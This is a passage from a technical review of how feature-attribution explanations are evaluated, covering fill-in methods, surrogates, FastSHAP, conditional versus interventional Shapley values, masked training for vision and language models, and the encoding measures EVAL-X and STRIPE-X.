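| Independent draws | 8.672 | 0.203 | 0.145 |
| Empirical | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| One neural network trained on coin-toss masks | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| Best separate regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 |

Independent draws did worst on all three datasets, by far on abalone, where every pair of features has a correlation above 0.775. Separate regressions were best or tied for best each time, but the best type changed with the model. It was projection pursuit regression for abalone, where the model was also a projection pursuit regression, and random forest for wine, where the model was also a random forest. Someone who wants to predict a real outcome has no model to match in this way. The study also tuned many of the regression methods but none of the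 fill-in methods, which gave the regressions an advantage.

The network trained on coin-toss masks is the study's closest method to EVAL-X, although it learned to predict a model's output instead of an observed outcome. VAEAC did better than this network on the diabetes and wine datasets and slightly worse on abalone. Filling in hidden features can therefore compete with training one model on random masks, at least for tables with about ten features. The study provides no evidence about images, since its largest dataset had only 14 features.

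Speed depends on how many predictions one needs. Explaining 250 inputs with Shapley values in the eight-feature simulations took almost 16 million calls to the model, because each input has 254 subsets to fill in. With one slow model, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes, while the projection pursuit regressions took less than two, nearly all of it for training. Scoring an explanation requires only the subset that the explanation selected, which removes most of the Gaussian method's disadvantage.

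Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN offer a way to skip the generative model. In Olsen and Christensen's results, TabPFN was faster and more accurate than VAEAC, a fill-in method, on the version of the abalone data that includes the animals' sex. On the wine data, however, TabPFN's best error of 0.129 was worse than that of every fill-in method in the table except independent draws.

### Fill-in as a defence against leakage

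Ellinson and colleagues use fill-in for a different purpose, to keep the mask hidden from the jointly trained predictor in their method, Hide&Seek. They argue that leakage is impossible if the replacement values come from the true distribution given x_S. Let Z be the completed input. Then

p(Z) = p(x_S) × p(x_H | x_S) = p(x),

so completed inputs have the same distribution as real ones, and the predictor can't tell which values are replacements.

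The argument holds for a fixed S, but a selector chooses S based on the whole input. The visible values then come only from inputs for which the selector chose S, so their distribution is no longer p(x_S).

An example with two fair, independent bits shows the problem. Suppose the selector keeps only x1 if x2 = 1 and only x2 if x2 = 0. The program redraws the other bit with a fair coin, which is its exact conditional distribution. In half of the inputs x2 is 0 and stays 0, and in the other half x2 is redrawn and comes up 1 half the time. In the completed input, x2 therefore equals 1 with probability 1/4, not 1/2. When the predictor receives x2 = 1, the selector must have chosen x1, and x2 must originally have been 1. When it receives x2 = 0, the probability that x2 was originally 1 is 1/3.

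Even if completed inputs had the same distribution as real ones, information could still leak. Let y equal x2, and let the selector keep x1 if it equals x2 and hide both bits otherwise. The four possible completed inputs are equally likely, as are the real ones. But the first bit always equals y when the selector keeps it, and equals y half the time when it is redrawn, so it matches y in 3/4 of cases. A jointly trained predictor can use this to score −0.562, although x1 carries no information about y and the fixed-subset score is −0.693. The predictor doesn't need to be told which values are replacements, because it learns from the training labels how completed inputs are related to y.

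With eleven such irrelevant bits, each kept only when it matches y, a majority vote over the completed bits would be right about 97% of the time. A selector penalized for each feature it shows would do better to show x2 itself or nothing, so these examples prove only that leakage is possible, not that training would produce it. They do fit Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, because whether the selector kept x1 is informative about y even when the value of x1 is known.

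Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for knockoffs, another kind of replacement they tried. Knockoffs are synthetic copies that one can swap for the real features in any fixed subset without changing the joint distribution. In their appendix, they note that this guarantee fails when the subset depends on the input, but they do not raise the same concern there about conditional draws.

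Fill-in makes some kinds of encoding less attractive. In the three-bit problem, if the selector shows only the bit that y copies and the program redraws the other two, the predictor receives plausible values for both a and b, with no indication of which one to use. Its best score is −0.509, compared with −0.325 if the explanation also shows c. Joint training with exact fill-in would therefore include c whenever the penalty per feature is below 0.184 nats, whereas L2X and INVASE always favour dropping it.

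However, −0.509 also differs from the fixed-subset score of −0.441, because the predictor's input doesn't show which values are real. Estimating F(y | x_S) requires a predictor trained beforehand on whole inputs, with its predictions averaged over many completions. This also works when the mask depends on the input, because the calculation takes x_S as given and neither the predictor nor the generative model was trained on the selector's choices.

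### What Hide&Seek does in practice

Sampling from the true conditional distribution is difficult, so Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently from the training values of that feature. It also blends the two values instead of choosing between them:

z = m × (real value) + (1 − m) × (random value),

where the selector sets m between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature counts as selected if m is above 0.5. A feature with m = 0.4 therefore counts as hidden, even though the blend still has a correlation of 0.55 with the real value if the feature is normally distributed. Ellinson and colleagues report that the masks closely matched the true rules on their synthetic data, so this may have mattered little there.

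On the three synthetic datasets with the control-flow feature x11, Hide&Seek selected x11 for 100% of inputs in the median run. Correlated features should make independent replacements easier to recognize, because a random value often doesn't fit the other features. Even with correlations of up to 0.9, Hide&Seek selected x11 for at least 99.4% of inputs, averaged over the three datasets. Knockoffs, which are meant to approximate conditional sampling more closely, did no better, and on one dataset they reduced the share of relevant features found from 98% to 89%. These tests show that Hide&Seek avoids one known form of leakage, but they do not cover others.

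Hide&Seek was less reliable with features from real credit card customers, for which Ellinson and colleagues generated outcomes by known rules. On the three datasets with a control-flow feature, it had higher F1 scores than INVASE and REAL-X, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On a simpler dataset where the same four features always matter, INVASE identified them perfectly, while Hide&Seek had an F1 score of 67 out of 100. Independent draws may partly explain these errors, because the features include bills and payments from consecutive months, and a random value for one month often won't fit the months around it. Ellinson and colleagues compared knockoffs with independent draws only on the synthetic features, so their results don't show whether independent draws contributed to the errors here.

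## Explaining a trained model instead of the data

A bank that has to justify refusing a loan may care more about what its own model responds to than about what predicts default. The standard is then the model's average output given the visible values, E[f(x) | x_S], where f(x) is the probability the model gives to a class, instead of F(y | x_S).

The two are the same if the model is exactly right, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a network has learned the rule of the three-bit problem but is overconfident, and outputs 0.99 where the true probability is 0.9 and 0.01 where it is 0.1. With only a = 1 visible, its average output is

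½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.745,

whereas the true probability of y = 1 is 0.7. EVAL-X learns from observed outcomes, so it would converge to 0.7. An evaluator for this network should give 0.745, overconfidence included.

### Training a surrogate

A surrogate is a random-mask evaluator that learns from the model's outputs instead of the observed outcomes. Its training works like that of EVAL-X, except that the target for each masked input is the set of class probabilities that the model gives to the complete input. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measure the distance between this target and the output of the surrogate g by squared error. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use the KL divergence instead and minimize

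E[ KL( f(x) ‖ g(masked x) ) ].

For given visible values, the only part of this loss that depends on g is −Σ E[f_y(x) | x_S] × log g_y, where the sum runs over the classes y. This is the negative of g's expected log score on outcomes drawn from the model, so the g that minimizes the loss is E[f(x) | x_S]. *Explaining by Removing* gives the general result. As with EVAL-X, the masks must be independent of the input, and the network must be flexible enough to treat each subset separately.

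A surrogate needs no labels, and its training targets are less noisy than observed outcomes. In the three-bit problem, when only a = 1 is visible, the targets from an exact model are 0.9 three quarters of the time and 0.1 otherwise, so their variance is 0.12. The observed outcomes, which are 0 or 1, have a variance of 0.21.

Frye and colleagues compared surrogates to both independent draws and a generative model on four datasets. The table shows each method's mean squared difference from the model's output on the full input.

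| Dataset | Independent draws | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The drug-use data have only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could average over matching records to estimate the score of an exact answer, which was 0.0436. The surrogate's score was 0.0005 higher, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in the estimated probability, compared with 0.10 for the generative model and 0.14 for independent draws. However, a generative model can be reused for every model of the same data, while a surrogate works only for the model it learned from.

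### Shapley values and FastSHAP

Researchers have mostly used surrogates to compute Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among all the features instead of selecting a few. Let v(S) be the value of showing subset S, here E[f(x) | x_S]. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and D is the total number. Equivalently, reveal the features one at a time in random order and record how much v changes when feature i appears. The average change over all orders is φ_i. The values add up to the model's output minus its overall average.

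Take a model that copies its first input, f = x1. Both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case to explain. With nothing visible, the average output is 0. With x1 visible it is 1, and with both visible it is still 1. With only x2 visible, the average output is the expected value of x1 given x2 = 1, which is 0.8. There are two orders in which to reveal the features, so

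φ_1 = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ_2 = ½ × (0.8 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.4.

Images have far too many subsets for an exact calculation. Kernel SHAP samples subsets and solves a least-squares problem for each input separately. FastSHAP trains a second network, the explainer, to output all the Shapley values of an input in one pass. Its training minimizes

E[ ( v(S) − v(nothing) − Σ φ_i )² ],

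where the inner sum runs over the features in S. The random subsets follow a weighting called the Shapley kernel, and the φ_i must add up to the correct total. In the two-feature example, this means minimizing (1 − φ_1)² + (0.8 − φ_2)² with φ_1 + φ_2 = 1, which again gives 0.6 and 0.4. Nobody has to compute a true Shapley value for the training data.

On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP pass. The reference values came from running Kernel SHAP to convergence on the same surrogate, so this test doesn't measure error in the surrogate.

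For images, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator to imitate the model on masked inputs. They then removed the most important regions first, or kept only the most important ones, and measured how often the evaluator still gave the model's original answer. The table shows this rate averaged over all proportions of the image removed or kept.

| Method | CIFAR-10, removing (lower is better) | CIFAR-10, keeping (higher is better) | Imagenette, removing | Imagenette, keeping |
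|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, hidden pixels set to zero | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP with a surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The first two rows differ only in how they hide features, and the surrogate improves all four scores. But the evaluator was trained in almost the same way as the surrogate, which probably favours methods that use a surrogate. The last two rows estimate the same Shapley values, so their differences of up to 0.12 must come from errors in at least one of the approximations.

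The evaluator also trained on coin-toss masks, so its training probably included few images as sparse or as nearly complete as those at either end of the test.

FastSHAP explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in about two seconds, while Kernel SHAP with a surrogate took more than seven and a half hours. FastSHAP first needed eleven and a half hours of training, compared with six for the surrogate alone, so it saves time only after about 720 images.

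### Credit for a feature the model never uses

In the two-feature example, x2 gets 0.4 of the credit for the output of a model that doesn't use it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the conditional average causes this error. If the hidden features are instead drawn independently of the visible ones, showing x2 = 1 leaves the average output at 0. The Shapley values are then 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, as expected from the formula f = x1.

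Conditional Shapley values can also make it look as if two strong influences cancelled out when the model uses only one input. Let x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The model outputs 0, its overall average, because it uses only x1, which is at its average. But the conditional Shapley values are −0.4 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. Credit also depends on which unused features are in the dataset. If someone adds nine exact copies of x1 that the model ignores, x1's share falls from 1 to 0.1, although the model hasn't changed.

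Shapley values assign zero to a feature that never changes the value function v. But when v is a conditional average of the model f, v can depend on x2 even if f does not. A nonzero conditional Shapley value therefore doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

Janzing and colleagues support independent draws with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers that go into the program. To find the effect of an input on the output, one would set that input to a chosen value and draw the others from their usual joint distribution. This preserves the correlations among the other inputs but breaks their link with the one that was set. The average output under this intervention equals the average over independent draws. The argument does not depend on a theory of how income affects debt or smoking affects blood pressure, because the program is designed so that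 its inputs cause its output.

If Janzing and colleagues are right, better conditional draws improve estimates of the wrong quantity. The errors that Aas and colleagues reported for Kernel SHAP were distances from the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues cite that work as an "improvement" they consider flawed, and would keep Kernel SHAP's independent draws as the correct calculation rather than an approximation.

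Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took the true credit for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Shapley values from independent draws were closer to this than those from conditional draws, both on simulated data and on smartphone motion data. But for a linear model that formula is the Shapley value under independent draws, so the comparison is circular.

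### Inputs that never occur

The main reply is that independent draws test the model on unrealistic inputs. When x1 = 1, x2 is below −1 in about 0.1% of real inputs but about 16% of independent draws. This is harmless for f = x1, which ignores x2. But a neural network has not been trained on such combinations, and its output on them may have nothing to do with how it treats real inputs.

Suppose x2 is always an exact copy of x1. The formulas x1, x2 and 3·x1 − 2·x2 then give the same output for every input that actually occurs. When both features equal 1, independent draws give x1 and x2 credits of 1 and 0 for the first formula, 0 and 1 for the second, and 3 and −2 for the third. The conditional average divides the credit equally in all three cases. Frye and colleagues describe the conditional values as measuring dependence on the information in a feature, and the values from independent draws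 as measuring dependence on the model's algebra.

Someone can exploit the difference to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the input for sex changed. The new network had the same test accuracy as the old one and made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. But its Shapley value for sex, computed with independent draws and averaged over the data, fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional Shapley values.

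This is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on independent draws to find discrimination, because the second network may have learned to infer sex from the other features. The conditional value can show that the predictions vary with sex, but it can't prove that the network infers sex, because it would also be nonzero for a network that used only job and working hours, if these are correlated with sex.

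Frye and colleagues also tested both averages on a case where they knew which features mattered. Each input had 20 noisy readings of a hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In the 1% of inputs that were outliers, the first five readings followed the opposite value. A model identified every outlier correctly, so a good explanation should have ranked those five features highest. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when there was little noise, and two thirds failed when there was more. The conditional average made far fewer errors. Independent draws do worse because mixing readings from different inputs creates new outliers, which raises the model's output even when the first five readings are hidden.

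### Which question each average answers

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real applications to argue that neither average is right in general. In the two-feature example, independent draws show that the program's output would not change if someone typed in a different x2. The conditional average shows how much learning x2 tells us about the output: learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8.

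An engineer who wants to know which inputs she can delete should use independent draws, as should an applicant who wants to know which entry on the form to correct. Someone who wants to learn about the world from an accurate model needs the conditional average. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest trained on the drug-use data to predict LSD use. They also trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and divided the gain in accuracy among the features. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the single forest. This supports the conditional average as a description of the data, without assuming that the single forest used every feature that received credit.

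*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the larger system in which it works. It adds a third option, in which an intervention on one real-world feature can change others. If x2 causes x1 in the example, raising x2 to 1 raises the expected x1 to 0.8, and the values are again 0.6 and 0.4. If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, changing x2 doesn't change x1, and the values are 1 and 0. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) develops this option and divides each feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. Unlike the other two averages, this option requires at least partial knowledge of the causal order.

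The word "interventional" has become confusing, since some papers use it for changes to the program's inputs and others for changes in the world. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the choice of average as an ongoing debate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says it is often the most consequential modelling choice in this kind of explanation, and asks authors to state which average they use.

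The objection is weaker for explanations that select features, but it still applies. If an explanation must completely determine the model's output, x1 qualifies in the two-feature example, and x2 qualifies only if the two are perfectly correlated. But when explanations must be short, the best one can be a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model averages ten noisy thermometer readings and ignores an eleventh, exact one. If the temperature and the noise in each reading all have a variance of 1, the model's output has a variance of 1.1. Knowing one noisy reading reduces this to 0.495, while knowing the exact reading reduces it to 0.1. The conditional average therefore ranks the exact reading as the best one-feature explanation, even though the model never uses it.

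### Vision transformers with missing patches

Another option with large models is to make the model itself accept incomplete inputs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, typically 196, and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, hide a patch by blocking all attention to it, so they don't need a placeholder colour.

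Blocking attention was not enough. Covert and colleagues removed random patches and measured how far the predictions moved from those on the full image. Most ways of hiding patches worked well when less than a quarter were missing. As more were removed, the unmodified models' predictions moved further from those on the full image. Fine-tuning the models on masked images fixed much of this, and blocking attention then worked about as well as setting the patches to zero.

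The fine-tuning uses the same KL loss as FastSHAP's surrogate and samples the number of visible patches uniformly. It produces an altered copy of the classifier, trained to approximate E[f(x) | x_S], where f is the original classifier. Scores from this copy apply to the original only as far as the copy has learned to match it. No copy is needed if developers train a classifier with random masking from the start and use that classifier.

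Covert and colleagues used the fine-tuned copy to train an explainer, ViT Shapley. On X-rays of bones and joints, they removed patches from the most to the least important and averaged the probability that the copy gave to the correct class. This average was 0.307 for ViT Shapley, 0.537 for the best of the ten other methods and 0.847 for a random order. They used the same copy to train the explainer and to score it, which could have inflated the result. But ViT Shapley also did best on Imagenette when scored with a separate evaluator similar to EVAL-X.

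The same experiment directly tests for leakage in ROAR. When Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on images without the most important patches, several other methods overtook ViT Shapley. They suspected that the retrained classifier was recognizing objects from the position and shape of the holes. A vision transformer gets each patch's position only from a code added to the patch, so they removed these codes and retrained. Accuracy then fell fastest with ViT Shapley when few patches were missing, which supports their suspicion.

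*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) avoids the compute needed to fine-tune a large model by applying a linear correction to the model's raw class scores, a method it calls MCal. Missingness bias is the distortion that blank regions cause in a model's predictions, for example by making one class look more likely whatever the image shows. The paper calls this bias superficial because a linear correction was sufficient in its experiments, but it notes that some kinds of model may be harder to correct. Because MCal adjusts only the original network's outputs, it can remove a general tilt towards one class but can't recover evidence that the network failed to extract from a partial image. A corrected output therefore need not equal E[f(x) | x_S].

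### Language models trained on masked text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example of what goes wrong with text. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the program replaces the word with a mask symbol and measures how the output changes. The mask symbol never appeared in training for this task, so the model's output for it depends on the starting weights and other accidents. Yet every explanation compares the model's prediction with that output.

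They note that in one sense there is nothing to correct, because replacing the words did change this model's prediction, whatever the reason. A model trained on masked text would be a different model. They argue for training it anyway because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, not its random seed.

Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a masked copy of every training text with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on masked texts improved by up to 22.9 points. They also point out that EVAL-X is a separate network, so its scores may not reflect how the task model behaves.

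The model's training can change which explanation method performs best. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the test measured how much confidence the model lost when only the selected words remained. LIME fits a simple linear model around each input, and Anchors looks for words that nearly always preserve the prediction.

| Method | Confidence lost, standard model | Confidence lost, model trained on masked text |
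|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 points | 27.1 points |
| Anchors | 11.9 points | 31.0 points |

Anchors is clearly better in the first column and clearly worse in the second. The columns are for different networks, each with its own explanations, so the results should differ somewhat. But Hase and colleagues think the standard model's scores are misleading, because it is easier to find odd fragments of text that make a model extremely confident when it wasn't trained on such inputs.

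*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the idea to any amount of masking. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Half of each training batch is left unmasked, and each text in the other half is masked at its own rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. Across 16 datasets, accuracy on unmasked texts did not fall, though some models needed up to about twice as much training, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two synthetic tasks.

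Madsen and colleagues then check whether texts masked according to an explanation are still in-distribution for the model. They record the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts and test whether its activations on the explanation-masked texts are unusual by comparison. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are in-distribution, since a statistical test can miss a difference, but other evaluations had rarely included any such check.

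To score an explanation, the program masks the most important words, recomputes the importance of the rest, and repeats until every word is masked. An explanation method scores better the further accuracy falls below its level under random masking. Methods that work by masking words did best. On film reviews, the top method was a search for the masking order that maximizes this score, which partly explains its lead. Like ROAR, the test uses what remains after the important words are removed, and it would have the same trouble detecting that an explanation left out a control-flow feature.

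Both language-model methods score the model that people would use, but only if it has had the new training. The masked copies carry the observed labels, so on partial inputs the network learns F(y | x_S) rather than its own average output. The overconfident network from the three-bit problem would learn to output 0.7 when only a = 1 is visible, although its average over complete inputs is 0.745. The network uses the same weights for partial and complete inputs, but the training does not require its output on a partial input to match its average over complete ones. Training the masked copy to match the network's own output on the complete text, as is done with surrogates, would bring the two closer.

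Madsen and colleagues worked only with models trained to fill in masked words. Most chatbots were trained to predict the next word instead and have no mask symbol. Madsen and colleagues suggest introducing one during further training, or telling the model that part of the text has been redacted, but they leave both to future work.

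## Explanations that score well while hiding what they used

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect explanations that convey the prediction through the choice of features. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) built explanations that do this and still score highly on EVAL-X. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

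Hsia and colleagues used film reviews labelled positive or negative, 1,600 for training and 200 for testing. A fine-tuned BERT language model classified 92.5% of the test reviews correctly. They then built each explanation from the classifier's answer alone. They counted an explanation as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy or AUROC on it was more than 10 points below the classifier's own.

Their first scheme compares how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurs in reviews of the predicted class and in reviews of the other class, then shows the tokens in the review with the highest ratios. The second scheme looks for tokens that make EVAL-X output the desired answer. With a copy of EVAL-X, one such token per review is enough to match the classifier's score. Without a copy, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and took a majority vote.

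| Tokens shown | EVAL-X accuracy, first scheme | EVAL-X accuracy, second scheme with imitations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

At ten tokens, the first scheme barely clears the 82.5% cutoff, and its accuracy varied by about 5 points between training runs of EVAL-X. At 50 tokens, it clears the cutoff easily.

Words like "dreadful" and "tedious" are evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X should give the first scheme's explanations credit for including them. The problem is with mixed reviews. Because the scheme shows only the words that agree with the answer, a reader who sees ten harsh words can't know that the review also contained ten kind ones.

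Hsia and colleagues also attacked two older scores, which are computed by running the classifier itself on masked text. One rewards confidence that stays high when only the explanation remains, and the other rewards confidence that drops when the explanation is removed. The two scores sum to at most 1. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the classifier in a program that recognizes masked texts and changes its confidence on them, without changing its answers on whole reviews. The average total rose from 0.14 to 0.78. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words reached 0.77, more than any real explanation method reached without it.

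### Why accuracy misses what the log score catches

Puli and colleagues prove what looks like the opposite result: an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. Their theorem assumes an exact evaluator and the log score. An explanation reaches the maximum only if F(y | x_S) = F(y | x) for almost every input. Averaging both sides over the inputs for which the method chose S gives

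F(y | x_S, e(x) = S) = F(y | x_S),

so the choice of S adds nothing to the values.

Hsia and colleagues reported only accuracy and AUROC. The three-bit problem, in which y copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, shows how much this matters. The scores below use the exact fixed-subset conditional.

| What the explanation shows | Accuracy | AUROC | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 70% | 0.70 | −0.611 |
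| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 90% | 0.90 | −0.441 |
| Everything | 90% | 0.90 | −0.325 |

The switching explanation in the second row hides c, yet its accuracy and AUROC equal those of the full input. The evaluator gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the full input. Accuracy and AUROC depend only on which side of one half the probabilities fall and how they order the examples, and neither changes here. Puli and colleagues found the same in simulations, where several encoding explanations tied with the best possible one on both measures.

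The choice of metric therefore removes the contradiction, but it may not fully explain the film-review results. Nobody has published log scores for those explanations. With 100 strongly negative words shown, even the exact F(y | x_S) might be close to certain, and the log score would then fall only slightly. The second scheme also searches for tokens that make EVAL-X give a particular answer, whether or not that answer is justified. A log score computed with a faulty evaluator has the same weakness.

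For an exact evaluator, the theorem extends to scores that are merely close to the maximum. The gap between the full-input score and the fixed-subset score has two parts:

- the full-input score minus the explanation-conditional score
- the explanation-conditional score minus the fixed-subset score

Neither part can be negative, and the second is what the method gains from its choice of features. An explanation that scores within 0.05 nats of the full input therefore can't gain more than 0.05 nats by encoding. A cutoff of 10 points of accuracy doesn't limit the gain in this way.

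### Encoding as a dependence

Puli and colleagues give encoding a formal definition. An explanation method encodes if, for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability, y and the event e(x) = S are dependent given x_S. They show that this requires two things at once:

1. The visible values don't settle whether the method chose S.
2. Among inputs with the same visible values, those for which it chose S have a different distribution of y from the rest.

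The switching explanation meets both conditions. Knowing that a = 1 does not reveal whether the method would show a, and the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. An explanation that shows c along with the relevant bit fails the first condition, because the value of c determines which bit is shown. A method that chose between a and b using an irrelevant fourth bit would fail the second condition, so it would not encode, even though nobody could predict its choice from the display.

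The definition covers different kinds of cases. Puli and colleagues imagine an explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis that shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither value is evidence about pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals whether pneumonia is likely. They also describe reviews that mention both a film and the reviewer's day. An explanation method could use "not great" to infer that the film was bad, then show "terrible", which described the day, because "terrible" is the more reliable sign of a negative review. The switching explanation belongs to a third type, in which the method hides a control-flow feature.

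### What a limit on length does to the guarantee

Puli and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong detectors of encoding. A score is a weak detector if every explanation with the highest possible score is free of encoding, and a strong detector if every explanation without encoding scores higher than every explanation with it. EVAL-X with the log score is a weak detector, but ROAR is neither because it gives its best score to the switching explanation.

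Weak detection helps only if explanations can achieve the best score. In the three-bit problem, the best score is −0.325, which requires showing two bits. If explanations may show only one, the best score is −0.441, and the switching explanation achieves it. An explanation that always shows the bit a hides nothing but scores only −0.611. So picking the one-bit explanation with the highest EVAL-X score can select one that encodes.

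This is a serious limitation because people usually want explanations to be short. A high price per feature has the same effect.

Strong detection is a demanding requirement, though, because an explanation that always shows c, which is useless on its own, must score higher than one that shows a relevant bit but hides why it is relevant. That ranking is right for someone checking a model for concealed influences, but probably wrong for someone who only wants to see some real evidence, because a = 1 raises the chance of y = 1 to 0.7 however the method chose it.

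### Charging for what the choice reveals

To get a strong detector, Puli and colleagues measure the dependence in the definition and subtract it from the EVAL-X score. Their measure, ENCODE-METER, is the mutual information between the outcome and the event that the method chose S, given the visible values, averaged over the explanations that the method produces:

φ(e) = E[ I( y ; 1[e(x) = S] | x_S ) ],

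where 1[e(x) = S] is 1 if the method chose S and 0 otherwise. It is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. The combined score is called STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X log score − α × φ(e),

where α is a weight that the user sets.

For the switching explanation, take a display of a = 1. The method chose a in half of the inputs with a = 1, and y = 1 has a probability of 0.9 in that half, 0.5 in the other half and 0.7 overall. With H(p) for the entropy of a two-way outcome with probability p,

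φ = H(0.7) − ½ H(0.9) − ½ H(0.5) = 0.611 − 0.163 − 0.347 = 0.102 nats (after rounding).

The other displays give the same figure by symmetry, so the STRIPE-X score for this explanation is −0.441 − 0.102α. It scores lower than always showing a when the weight α is above about 1.7, and lower than showing nothing, which scores −0.693, when α is above about 2.5.

An explanation without encoding never scores below the negative entropy of the outcome (−0.693 for two equally common classes), because the values it shows can only help predict the outcome. If the calculations are exact, any explanation that scores lower must therefore involve encoding. An explanation with mild encoding may still score above this threshold.

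On real data both terms need estimating. The procedure goes through five steps:

1. Train a random-mask evaluator to estimate F(y | x_S).
2. Run the explanation method on the data and record which subset it chose for each input.
3. Train a second network to predict, from the values in S, whether the method chose S. The network receives the outcome half of the time and a placeholder for it the other half.
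4. For each test explanation, draw outcomes from the evaluator and compute the KL divergence between the second network's predictions with and without the outcome.
5. Average these divergences and subtract α times the average from the EVAL-X score.

In the three-bit problem, an exact second network that receives only a = 1 would give a probability of 0.5 that the method chose a. Learning that y = 1 raises this to 0.64, and learning that y = 0 lowers it to 0.17. The average divergence is again 0.102 nats.

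The second network learns the choices of one explanation method, so each new method needs its own network. Puli and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this extra training. A generative model draws complete inputs that match the visible values and the outcome, and the program runs the explanation method on each to check whether it chooses S again.

### No single weight is enough

Puli and colleagues prove that for any explanation that encodes and any that doesn't, some weight ranks the non-encoding one higher. That weight can depend on the pair, and weaker encoding may require a larger weight.

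The three-bit problem shows that no fixed weight works for every pair. Suppose a selector uses some irrelevant noise to show the bit that y copies in 52% of inputs and the other bit in 48%. The visible bit then equals y with probability

0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.708,

which raises the EVAL-X score from −0.611 for always showing a to −0.604. ENCODE-METER is only 0.00015 nats, so even a weight of 20 subtracts just 0.003. This explanation encodes, and it still beats always showing a. A larger weight would reverse the order, but then a selector with a smaller imbalance would slip through, because halving the imbalance halves the gain and cuts the penalty to about a quarter. STRIPE-X with any fixed weight is therefore not quite a strong detector by Puli and colleagues' own definition. In practice this matters little, since the encoding that escapes is slight.

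### Cats, dogs and a weight of 20

Puli and colleagues used a weight of 20 in all their experiments because it ranked the explanations they knew were encoding below those they knew were not. In their test with photographs, a colour determines which of two animals sets the label.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes | EVAL-X log score | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant animal | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
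| Always the lower animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch whose own prediction best fits the full prediction | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The upper colour patch for one answer, the lower for the other | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks two of the encoding explanations above the one that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69 and the other two above it. But cases like these guided the choice of weight, so this separation is not an independent test.

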